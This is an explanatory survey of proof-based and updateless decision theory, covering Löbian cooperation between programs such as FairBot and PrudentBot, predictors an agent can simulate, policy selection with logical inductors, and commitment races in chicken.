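CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4. FairBot passes because it defects against DefectBot, since PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 can show that no such proof exists. PrudentBot therefore treats FairBot as another FairBot would, and the two cooperate by the argument above. PrudentBot also passes its own test, so two PrudentBots cooperate. If the DefectBot test used PA alone, PrudentBot couldn't cooperate with itself, because PA can't prove its own consistency.

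The test includes DefectBot because it needs some third program. Suppose a program bases its choice only on what PA can prove about how its opponent plays against it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA can prove the same of CooperateBot, so the program can't distinguish the two and cooperates with both.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Another opponent, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that PA proves cooperate with DefectBot.

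### Searches with a length limit

FairBot's test has no limit on proof length, so no ordinary program can always complete it. A limit might seem to prevent cooperation, because each program would have to prove that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on, until both reach the limit and defect.

Andrew Critch published a bounded form of Löb's theorem in 2019 that applies to FairBots with a limit on proof length. Let φ(k) be a statement about a number k, and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k symbols". If the proof system proves that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for every k above some point, then for all sufficiently large k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. Take φ(k) to be "a FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". The implication is easy to prove from the program's code, because a FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof within its limit that its opponent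 cooperates. Two such FairBots therefore cooperate once k is large enough.

A search long enough to find the proof may still be far out of reach. Slepnev guessed that the proof for his 2010 programs might be about 10,000 bits long, which would mean trying some 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. A commenter estimated that a worldwide computing effort could search proofs up to about 100 bits long, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500.

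In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the bounded theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. Critch had assumed that a system can check its own proofs with a modest increase in proof length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker version of this assumption for a particular system based on PA, and showed that the weaker version is enough.

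They also settled the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, which had been an open problem since 2022. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a length limit. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is the same program with cooperation and defection swapped. Two CupodBots defect against each other for the same Löbian reason that two DupocBots cooperate, so the outcome depends on whether the programs search for a proof of cooperation or of defection.

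Suppose DupocBot plays CupodBot and both have the same limit on proof length. Swapping C and D everywhere turns each program into the other and each proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. Since nobody can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit is.

Duclaux and colleagues gave both of PrudentBot's searches the same limit k. For large k, this version cooperates with itself only if the proof system can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction of length about k. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. PrudentBot's original version avoided this problem by using PA+1. Giving the DefectBot test a much longer limit might also avoid it. Commenters on Slepnev's post had suggested this for a similar case.

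### A fixed test and a comparison of payoffs

FairBot and PrudentBot are not UDT agents. Their code doesn't mention payoffs, and FairBot would run the same test if mutual cooperation had a payoff of zero. The programmer has already judged that the test suits the Prisoner's Dilemma. A proof-based agent that maximizes utility has to work this out for itself, so it must infer how the opponent's output depends on its own.

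That is easy against a copy and surprisingly hard against FairBot. Call the maximizer M. To see that defecting is worth only 1, M needs to prove "if M defects, FairBot defects". FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that M cooperates, so this amounts to:

$$\Box(M = C) \rightarrow M = C$$

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves that M cooperates, then M cooperates" only if it also proves that M cooperates. When FairBot plays its own copy, the corresponding formula is obvious from its code, which says to cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. M's code says only to take the action with the best provable consequence, so PA would have to prove that M cooperates before M could prove its reason for cooperating.

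Modal UDT falls back on its default action for the same reason when Omega fills the box only if it can prove that the agent one-boxes, because this is the same test FairBot uses. If the opponent also maximizes utility, M must determine what the opponent can prove about M, which in turn depends on what M can prove about the opponent.

Programs that test implications can also fall into the trap of the five-and-ten problem. Critch and colleagues had described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you defect". They expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone:

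- Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, you defect" is provable, because its "if" part is provably false.
- DIMCID would find that proof and defect.
- The system can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that DIMCID defects.

The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code. DIMCID gives up mutual cooperation on the basis of a conditional that is true only because DIMCID defects. FairBot avoids this by searching for a proof that the opponent cooperates, without conditioning on its own choice.

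### Choosing among bargains

Being able to read each other's code adds cooperative equilibria but doesn't remove mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria among eight programs, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. In one group of equilibria both players always cooperate, and in another both always defect. In a mixed equilibrium, mutual cooperation occurs with probability 11/18 and each player gets 1.5 on average.

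Löb's theorem can be used to prove what two given programs do, but not to predict which programs the players will submit. Duclaux and colleagues therefore simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With these eight programs, every population they started at random ended in full cooperation.

The programs then saw only part of the information about their opponents. Transparency was the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing an opponent they would cooperate with, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. These thresholds come from one small set of programs, so the exact numbers may not hold for other sets.

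In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Dai's game with payoffs of 4 and 5 is harder because the two good outcomes favour different players. Suppose A gets 5 if it plays C while B plays D, and B gets 5 if the roles are reversed. Each program searches for a proof that one of these outcomes will happen and, if it finds one, makes the move that outcome requires.

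If both programs check A's favourite deal first, a proof that they will carry out that deal would lead them to do so. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so A gets 5. By the same argument, the programs carry out whichever deal comes first on a shared list, so B gets 5 if B's favourite is first.

Now suppose that each program first checks the deal that is best for it. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that both deals are provable. If both were, each program would act on the deal it checked first, both would play C, and neither deal would happen. PA therefore proves neither deal, and each program falls back on its programmed default. To do better, the programs would have to check the deals in the same order, but each puts a different deal first.

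In the discussion of his 2010 post, Slepnev separated the problem of enforcing an agreement from the problem of deciding which agreement is fair. He thought that either matching source code or Löbian proofs could enforce almost any idea of fairness. Barasz and colleagues similarly concluded that programs like FairBot can turn any finite game between them into a bargaining game, but that this leaves the bargaining problem unsolved. They left open what happens when three programs must divide a fixed prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

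## An agent that can simulate its predictor

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and does worse because of it. Slepnev (2011) published it in *Example decision theory problem* under the name "agent simulates predictor". Drescher commented there that he had distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Dai and others were already discussing.

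As a world program, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, the problem looks like this:

```
def world():
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent can run predictor() from beginning to end, but the predictor doesn't have enough computing power to run agent(). It relies instead on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much computing power the agent has.

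1. The agent runs predictor() and learns its output. From then on it can prove what is in the opaque box, whatever agent() returns.
2. If the output is 1, the box is full. Two-boxing then implies $1,001,000 and one-boxing implies $1,000,000, so the agent two-boxes.
3. If the output is 2, the box is empty. Two-boxing implies $1,000 and one-boxing implies nothing, so the agent two-boxes again.
4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without running the agent. It concludes that the agent will two-box, so it returns 2 and leaves the box empty.

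The agent gets $1,000. A program that simply returned 1 would have got $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can predict its output.

The prediction comes true in this problem, even though the agent treats it as independent of its choice. One reader thought this was a contradiction, but the prediction and the choice differ only in the agent's reasoning, when it considers one-boxing with an empty box. In Nesov's world2(), the agent ruled out such combinations because it knew that agent2() == agent(). Here it knows the output of predictor() itself, which is enough for it to conclude that two-boxing is better.

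### Who can trace whose search

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models this as two proof searches. Omega searches all proofs up to length N in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. It fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent searches PA proofs with no length limit and, like modal UDT, checks the payoffs from best to worst, starting with $1,001,000.

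- Omega's search is finite, so PA can trace it to the end and prove what Omega does.
- If Omega fills the box, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent finds this on its first pass and two-boxes.
- If Omega leaves the box empty, the best payoff that PA can prove is $1,000, for two-boxing. The agent two-boxes.
- ZFC has short proofs of all this, so Omega finds a proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

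The result changes if the two searches are swapped, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N and Omega searches PA proofs of any length. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does, and Omega finds that proof. ZFC can prove that Omega will find it. The agent therefore proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, and it one-boxes.

If PA is sound, it can't prove that Omega is right about the first agent, so we can't solve the agent's problem just by telling it that Omega is always right. PA already proves that Omega predicts two-boxing. If it also proved that the prediction matches the choice, it would prove that the agent doesn't one-box, and hence that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent would find that theorem on its first pass and one-box, so PA would have proved something false.

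A commenter on Slepnev's post called the predictor's stronger axioms an unfair advantage. If each side had an axiom stating that the other's system is consistent, both systems would be inconsistent. Someone also suggested, about the two proof searches, that the agent may be right to two-box because it doesn't know that Omega's system is consistent, but still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and not that it leads to $1,000,000. The problem doesn't depend on the advantage in axioms, because agents that use probabilities run into it too.

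### The human who writes 9

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, in which the weaker player profits directly. A human and a UDT agent each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely.

The human doesn't know how UDT works, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him and finds that he writes 9. It can then get $1 by writing 1, and nothing by writing any higher number, so it writes 1.

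The human gains because the agent can simulate him and choose its number in response to his, which lets him choose the division. If the agent couldn't simulate him, he would have no reason to expect it to write 1, and writing 9 would probably leave him with nothing. He shouldn't write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein compare his position to a first-mover advantage, although neither player sees the other's number before writing.

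The agent would do better if it were known for always writing 5, because the human would then write 5 too. But it would get nothing if the human wrote 9 anyway. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor has no interests and responds only to what it expects the agent to do, so an agent that predictably one-boxes loses nothing by ignoring its simulation.

### Updateless about observations only

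UDT is supposed to keep an agent from abandoning a good strategy because of something it has learned. It fails here because the agent learns the contents of the box by deduction. UDT 1.1 sets aside the agent's input while ranking strategies, but this agent has no input, and its only strategies are "one-box" and "two-box". The agent judges both using everything it has proved, including the output of predictor(). If a camera had shown it the empty box, the image would have been input, and UDT would still have considered the possibility of a full box, but a proof that the box is empty rules that possibility out.

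Extra computing time can therefore cost the agent money. A commenter on Demski's post *Predictable Exploration* considered an Omega that fills the box if it can prove, within a time limit, that the agent one-boxes. Suppose the agent stops thinking long before Omega does. It can reason that if it one-boxes now, the record of its short run will be a proof that Omega can find, so it will get $1,000,000. It has no time to prove that anything leads to more, so it one-boxes and gets the million. With enough time to run Omega's whole search, it would two-box and get $1,000.

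An agent that always stopped early would do badly at problems that reward hard thinking. Ideally, a short search would decide whether to stop or continue, but the commenter doubted that a proof-based agent could do this. The agent would have to decide early enough to prove that Omega can still follow its reasoning. It would also have to decide late enough to have checked that Omega's proofs don't lead to false conclusions, since otherwise it can't rule out getting the money from both boxes. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it probably can't do both.

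### Choosing a policy early and thinking afterwards

An agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can trust a stronger reasoner without proving that the reasoner is consistent. The proposals below use a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and improves these probabilities as it runs.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, splits the decision into two stages. Let Pₙ be the inductor's probabilities at stage n, when the agent must act, and let f(n) be a much earlier stage. At stage f(n) the agent chooses a policy, here a rule that takes the later probabilities Pₙ and returns an action. Then it thinks until stage n and applies the rule:

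$$\text{policy}_n = \underset{p}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; E_{f(n)}\big(U \mid \text{the agent follows } p\big), \qquad A(n) = \text{policy}_n(P_n)$$

One possible choice is f(n) = log n. With logarithms in base 2, an agent that acts at stage one million would choose its policy at about stage 20. The agent can still use what it learns after that, because one of the available policies is to take whichever action looks best at stage n. It can choose this policy at the early stage whenever it expects the extra knowledge to help.

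In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the predictor runs its own inductor to stage g(n), which comes before n. By stage n, the agent can compute exactly what the predictor did. But the agent chooses its policy at stage f(n), and if f(n) is far enough below g(n), it can't yet do that computation. It expects the predictor to work out whichever policy the agent picks, so it expects the box to be full if it picks one-boxing. It therefore picks one-boxing, and it still one-boxes after learning what the box contains.

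The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor puts in the full million whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent does best to one-box with a probability just above that, which earns it about $50 extra on average. If the amount is proportional to the predicted probability p of one-boxing, the agent's expected payoff is

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p)$$

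and it should one-box every time.

The early stage evaluates a policy by conditioning on it, as EDT would, but it avoids one of EDT's best-known mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that invests in shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. He sends a letter, which explains all this and asks for the money, only if there is no scandal and he predicts the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts it wouldn't. Once the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal.

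Before the letter arrives, the two policies have these average costs:

- **Paying:** 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million.
- **Refusing:** 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

The choice of policy doesn't change the chance of a scandal, and an agent that chooses its policy early enough refuses to pay.

Demski called the method "just a dirty trick". It works if the agent chooses its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the fact that it should ignore, and the theory doesn't specify when that is. The set of policies it considers also has to grow slowly, because with too many new policies, the one that looks best is likely to be one that the inductor has overrated. Once the agent has chosen a policy, it can't change it. A clever policy might keep looking for better ones and imitate them, but nothing guarantees that the agent will choose a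 clever policy at that early stage.

### Letting the predictor foresee the experiments

An agent of this kind also needs to try its actions, because its beliefs about the results of an action it never takes may stay wrong forever, as in the five-and-ten problem. The usual solution is to have the agent occasionally act at random, using a source of randomness that its own inductor can't predict.

Such exploration misleads the agent in Drescher's problem. Suppose the agent faces the problem repeatedly. The predictor, which has less computing power, can't foresee the rare random choices either, so what it puts in the box doesn't depend on them. Whenever the agent compares the two actions, it finds that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. It two-boxes more and more often, the predictor notices, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a round. *Predictable Exploration* explains that the agent has learned what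 happens when it one-boxes *unpredictably*, but the million goes to agents that one-box predictably.

The obvious fix is to let others foresee the experiments, but this causes two problems:

- If the agent can foresee its own experiments, it is certain which action it will take, and its beliefs about the alternatives become unreliable again.
- Other players can take advantage. An agent that cooperates predictably in a Prisoner's Dilemma invites its opponent to defect, so it learns to defect itself.

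Choosing early solves the first problem. The exploration only has to be unpredictable to the inductor at stage f(n), which makes the choice. A predictor that runs to a later stage can work out which occasions are experiments. When an experiment selects one-boxing, the predictor foresees it and fills the box, so the agent learns that the policy earns a million.

For the second problem, Demski suggests experimenting with policies instead of single actions. One policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. An opponent that cooperates more gets more cooperation in return, and two NicerBots push each other towards full cooperation. A suitable opponent cooperates when it sees that the agent is about to try NicerBot, so the agent learns that NicerBot gets good results.

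Demski noted gaps in this account. Some standard agents built on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot. A shrewder opponent might also train the agent to be generous by defecting on purpose and cooperating only when the agent tries something much more generous. Like the human who writes 9, that opponent benefits because the agent adapts.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Another proposal, asymptotic decision theory, needs no exploration. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent starts with a finite list of possible strategies and a finite list of *embedders*. An embedder is a model of the environment into which one can insert any strategy and read off the payoff. In each round the agent does the following:

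1. It inserts its own decision procedure into each embedder and discards those whose predicted payoff doesn't match what it really gets.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much it could earn by choosing the best strategy for that embedder.
3. It picks the embedder that promises the most, and plays the best strategy for it.

The third step is optimistic, but an embedder that predicts more utility than the agent receives will tend to fail the first step's test the next time.

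In Drescher's problem, the correct embedder inserts a strategy everywhere the agent's decision matters, including in the predictor's reasoning. "Always one-box" then earns $1,000,000 a round, and "always two-box" earns $1,000. If the agent learns to use this embedder, it one-boxes even if it knows what the predictor will do, because it compares payoffs inside the embedder, where the prediction changes with the strategy.

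This success depends on having the correct embedder on the list. Someone has to supply a model in which the prediction responds to the strategy, just as someone has to supply FDT's graph. Demski thought policy selection achieved what asymptotic decision theory was meant to achieve, because the inductor's early beliefs serve as the embedder and nobody has to write one by hand.

One difficulty with the theory is that the list of embedders must be finite, because with an infinite list an optimistic agent can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, and for every n some embedder predicts n shocks followed by endless rewards. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder still fits its experience and predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing.

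The theory optimizes each choice separately, so it doesn't naturally handle sequences of choices, and its agent doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. The agent can also do worse than a strategy on its list even in problems where the same action always brings the same payoff, contrary to the original paper's claim. In one counterexample, Omega predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and the agent values it at $10. The agent keeps calculating that either fixed choice would have earned about $500 on average, so it alternates unpredictably between them, taking the shiny box about half the time. Omega always predicts correctly, so the agent averages about $5.

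This is one of the evil problems that also affect modal UDT, and one could dismiss it as unfair. It is harder to dismiss a simpler counterexample, in which the agent must make the same move as an opponent who chooses between two moves with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent would win every time if it always made one of the moves, because the opponent would always make that move too. But the original theory breaks ties by mixing equally good strategies, so both players choose at random and match only half the time.

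Researchers set the theory aside for a while because they thought it would crash into itself in the game of chicken. The writeup shows that this argument confused two agents with different lists of embedders. It proposes a narrower class of fair problems, in which the agent would never do better by wrongly believing that it was in some other environment, and leaves open whether the theory does well on all of them. The best candidate for a counterexample in the writeup is also a game of chicken, so the original worry may still be correct.

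### No right moment to choose

Policy selection needs no list of embedders, but it needs a function f, and no choice of f suits every problem. For any f that gives the agent time to form sensible beliefs, there is a predictor so weak that the agent has already worked out the prediction by stage f(n) and so two-boxes. A slower-growing f handles this predictor, but the agent then chooses its policy using an inductor that has barely started. The inductor's probabilities may be badly wrong at that stage, and it may give serious weight to absurd possibilities that a little more computation would have ruled out.

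Some problems leave the agent no suitable time to choose its policy. Demski describes an agent whose creator studied its code and ran it only if it would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. It sees a reason to plant them only if it chooses its policy while it still thinks it might not exist. But if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent or data from the agent's senses, it can infer that the agent exists before the agent chooses any policy.

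In the comments on Demski's post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could watch for problems like these from the start and decide what to do as soon as it recognized one. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognize them. Richard Ngo suggested a chain of choices, in which a very early stage decides how a slightly later stage will choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that each additional early stage gives more protection against learning too much, but also more opportunity for a foolish choice. He thought the general problem can't be solved, because nobody can know which information to ignore unless they are lucky in their starting beliefs or think about the information at length, which means taking it into account.

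Demski thought an agent that chose too early might give up control to beings we don't believe exist, while one that chose too late might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason the same way. He therefore preferred to draw on human intuitions about which facts to ignore, and Soto agreed that this was more promising than a general theorem.

The timing is even harder to choose when other agents are involved. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* pointed out that an agent that decides early can always decide to wait, but one that has waited can't go back and decide early. This favours deciding early, which also gives other agents time to foresee the choice and adapt to it. But if two players of the number-writing game both settle on 9 before either has worked out what the other will do, neither gets anything.

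## A bet on a digit of pi: ignoring mathematical facts as well as observations

In Drescher's problem, the agent loses money because it calculates what its predictor did. Nesov had raised a similar difficulty in 2009, when he replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega says it has just worked out the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8. Since 8 is even, Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, if the agent would have paid $100 for an even digit.

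To an agent that can't compute the digit, odd and even are equally likely, so being willing to pay is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Once the agent computes the digit, the probability that it is odd drops to zero.

Under UDT, an agent keeps counting possibilities it has ruled out. With the coin, the ruled-out possibility is a consistent world in which the coin landed the other way. But no consistent world has an odd 10,000th digit of pi. An agent that searches for proofs can't evaluate the case where the digit is odd, because PA proves the digit is even, so assuming it is odd implies every payoff.

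One reader worried that Omega could look up the digit first and play only when it is even, taking $100 every time. Nesov answered that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. One way to ensure this is to ask the agent for a random number before telling it about the game, and use that number to pick the digit. Choosing the number then works much like tossing a coin, because about half the numbers lead to an odd digit.

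### How Omega finds out what the agent would have done

If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it had been even. In Nesov's version, Omega edits the agent's program. Suppose that the program is

```
if is_odd(pi_digit(n)):
    give("$100")
```

and that n is 10,001. That digit is 5, so the program pays when it runs normally. Omega replaces the whole test with "False", as though the digit were even, and runs the result. The edited program doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing.

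A coin toss reaches the agent as an input, which is easy to change, but the parity of a digit comes from a calculation that could be anywhere in the agent's code, perhaps in an unrecognizable form. Nesov thought the meaning of the problem would show which part to edit. A reader asked what Omega would do if the bet were about whether 0 is even, and concluded that the answer would depend on arbitrary details of Omega's program. Nesov replied that such a basic fact affects much more of the agent's reasoning, which makes the edit harder but not meaningless.

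Omega could avoid editing the code by telling the agent that the digit is even and seeing what it does. This is well defined, but an agent that can check the digit can take advantage of it by paying only if its own calculation shows an odd digit:

- **The digit is even.** Omega asks for $100. The agent confirms that the digit is even and refuses, so it loses nothing.
- **The digit is odd.** Omega runs a copy of the agent and tells it that the digit is even. The copy finds that the digit is odd and pays, so Omega gives the agent $10,000.

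This strategy is worth $5,000 on average, which is $50 more than always paying. Here the agent does better by using its calculation.

To rule this out, one could ask what the agent would have done if it had checked the digit and found it even. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that the question has no answer when the digit is odd, since a correct check would have shown it was odd. One could suppose that the check malfunctioned, but then the agent has to doubt its own reasoning.

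Dai was willing to accept such doubt. If Omega edits programs, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has edited its code, so it should act as if it didn't know, and pay. This extends the argument that an agent facing Omega may itself be Omega's simulation, and it doesn't require the agent to care about an impossible world. The argument fails if Omega predicts the agent without running an edited copy.

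### A prior that survives the calculation

Another argument for paying doesn't involve doubt. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi writes a program P to face Omega in its place. P will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI will receive whatever P wins. The AI only has to decide whether P should pay if asked, which amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks odd and even are equally likely should accept, so it should write a P that pays even after computing that the digit is even.

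An AI that can rewrite itself is in the same position with its future self. To avoid wanting to bind its later self, it needs a "logical prior" that it never revises. It would have to keep paying even after the digit became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. This is startling, according to the post, because it means accepting bargains to benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

How much an agent should pretend not to know also matters when agents bargain. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* considers agents with different goals that are building an AI to serve them all. They could agree now on each goal's weight, but those weights will probably look wrong once they know more mathematics. They could let the AI set the weights later, using a formal bargaining rule. Or they could bargain as though they knew even less than they do, since some deals appeal only to parties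 who don't yet know which of them a mathematical fact favours.

An updateless answer therefore needs probabilities assigned to mathematical statements before the calculation, and a rule for which later results to ignore. Standard probability theory provides neither, because it gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start. It suits someone like Alexei, the video game player in *Embedded Agency*, who can hold the whole game in his head and always knows what follows from its rules, even if he is unsure which game he is playing.

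### Prices for unproved statements

In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) introduces the subject by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. A sensible person who can't work it out would give each of the ten digits a probability of about one tenth. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for arriving at such probabilities by treating them as prices in a market.

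Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price on a given day is the statement's probability that day. A separate process keeps proving theorems and adding them to a list. The traders are computer programs that use past and present prices to compute what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

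A trader's performance depends on what its shares would be worth under each assignment of truth and falsity consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

If such a market kept pricing "this digit is even" at $0.30 for a long series of digits that it couldn't yet compute, a trader could buy shares for one digit after another, keeping its unsettled bets small. About half of the shares would eventually pay $1, for an average profit of $0.20 a share, and the trader's gains would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach $0.50, unless some efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits. Once the list of theorems settles whether a particular digit is even, the price for that digit moves to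 $0 or $1.

The algorithm follows a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget. Every day it sets prices at which their combined orders would make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because each order must change continuously with the price.

Demski's policy selection uses these prices to handle the mathematical coin. An early stage of the inductor chooses the rule that the agent follows later. Demski shows that the agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard to compute at the early stage. At that stage an odd digit still has a price of about $0.50, so paying looks like a better policy than refusing. The agent then keeps to the policy after it computes the digit.

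The later prices can't be used for this, because once the market learns that the digit is even, shares in any statement that includes "the digit is odd" become nearly worthless. Dividing one of these tiny prices by another gives an unreliable estimate of the probability of an outcome given an odd digit. A bet that counts only if the digit is odd will never pay out, so no trader can make money by correcting an unreasonable estimate. The prices also don't determine how much the agent should care about the refuted branch, since they measure probability, not value.

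One could try to keep the branch open by using a universal inductor, a variant that is never shown any theorems and whose prices form a consistent probability distribution at every stage. But researchers became less confident that an agent could be fully updateless after they worked through how this inductor would handle the bet on pi.

### Too little thought or too much

Garrabrant explains the difficulty in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*. In ordinary models of UDT, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing the world. Its first self can choose a complete strategy, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. If the agent also learns mathematics over time, its later selves are smarter than the first. The first self can't list what to do after each possible calculation, so it has to hand control to a complicated program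 that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to direct a more powerful AI.

Forming the prior also takes computation. An agent can plan for every possible observation, but if it first runs an inductor to get sensible probabilities, it learns the results of that computation without having planned how to respond to them. If it skips the computation, it has only poor probabilities to plan with.

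Demski accepts, as in the case of Drescher's predictor, that an agent that chooses its policy early enough to ignore a fact may choose it badly. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he also considers UDT 2, a version that decides how long to think before choosing a policy. For this to work, the agent's first beliefs must at least be good enough for it to recognize how poor they are, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs this early. Ideally, early beliefs would allow for everything that later calculations might show, so that a policy chosen early would respond well to the results, but nobody has found such beliefs.

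Soto describes a similar trade-off in his post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Knowing the digit helps the agent whenever the right action depends on it, but acting on that knowledge stops the agent from cooperating with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. The agent faces the same choice for every other mathematical fact. As with policy selection, he doubts that the agent can learn everything first and decide afterwards what to use.

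Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this picture of an agent afraid of information didn't match updatelessness as he understood it. He argued that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent needn't avoid learning, but said it must decide beforehand which of its actions will depend on which facts, and that this decision varies with the prior. Yudkowsky is right that the agent can safely know the digit, but his answer assumes a past self that could specify how to respond, and Garrabrant's difficulty is how to get such a past self.

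A simpler proposal in the same thread is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays when Omega uses an ordinary coin. It refuses to pay when the bet is on a digit of pi that it has already computed, but its proposer doubted that this situation would come up often. If it did, the agent could build another agent bound to pay.

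Soto had several objections:

- The line between the two kinds of fact isn't sharp, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued. For example, someone who reads a digit of pi off a calculator learns mathematics by observation.
- Other agents may not follow the rule, and may profit from agents that do.
- The agent would have to build its bound successor before thinking much about the problem, so it might bind the successor badly.

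The commenter replied that the line is clear enough in practice, because one can specify a prior over universes and a channel for observations, and count everything the agent works out internally as calculation. He was also willing to lose some money to avoid the mess of ignoring mathematics. Demski is also drawn to this position. He still thinks it wise to be updateless about observations and says updatelessness doesn't seem to make sense for logical uncertainty, but he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently. He suggests, as one option, an agent that learns to be updateless by learning to get the right answers in the problems UDT was designed to solve.

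The proposal looks like the best of these compromises for an agent acting alone, since the bet on pi is the main thing it gives up. It is less attractive when other agents try to predict what the agent will calculate.

### Racing to commit

In the game of chicken, suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both lose 10. A driver who is certain to go straight gains in the same way as the human who writes 9, because an opponent who foresees this does best to swerve. By committing early, a UDT agent can therefore bully an agent that updates.

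The trouble starts when both drivers commit early. Suppose that each thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will give way. Going straight then seems to be worth

$$0.95 \times 4 - 0.05 \times 10 = 3.3$$

which is more than a driver can get by swerving. Both go straight and both lose 10. More thought would have corrected the 95%, but a driver who thinks longer may discover that the other has already committed, and by then its best reply is to swerve. This is a *commitment race*. Demski calls it "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

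He adds that choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, and that each agent has less time to do it. Separate agents also lack the shared starting point that lets copies coordinate under UDT 1.1. People can usually assume that others have roughly similar beliefs because they have learned from the same world. An updateless agent sets aside much of what it has learned, so it would have to guess how the other agent reasons without that knowledge.

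One reply is that an agent shouldn't treat accurate information about others as a danger. It could be designed so that learning of another's commitment doesn't make it give in, although it would then crash into a driver who really can't swerve. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to find an outcome that they can't all improve on. Soto answers that this is more like beating a copy of oneself at Go than beating a human, because as one side gets better at finding ways to take a larger share, so does the other. He thinks such agents will more likely than not fail to settle on a common way of being updateless that lets them coordinate easily.

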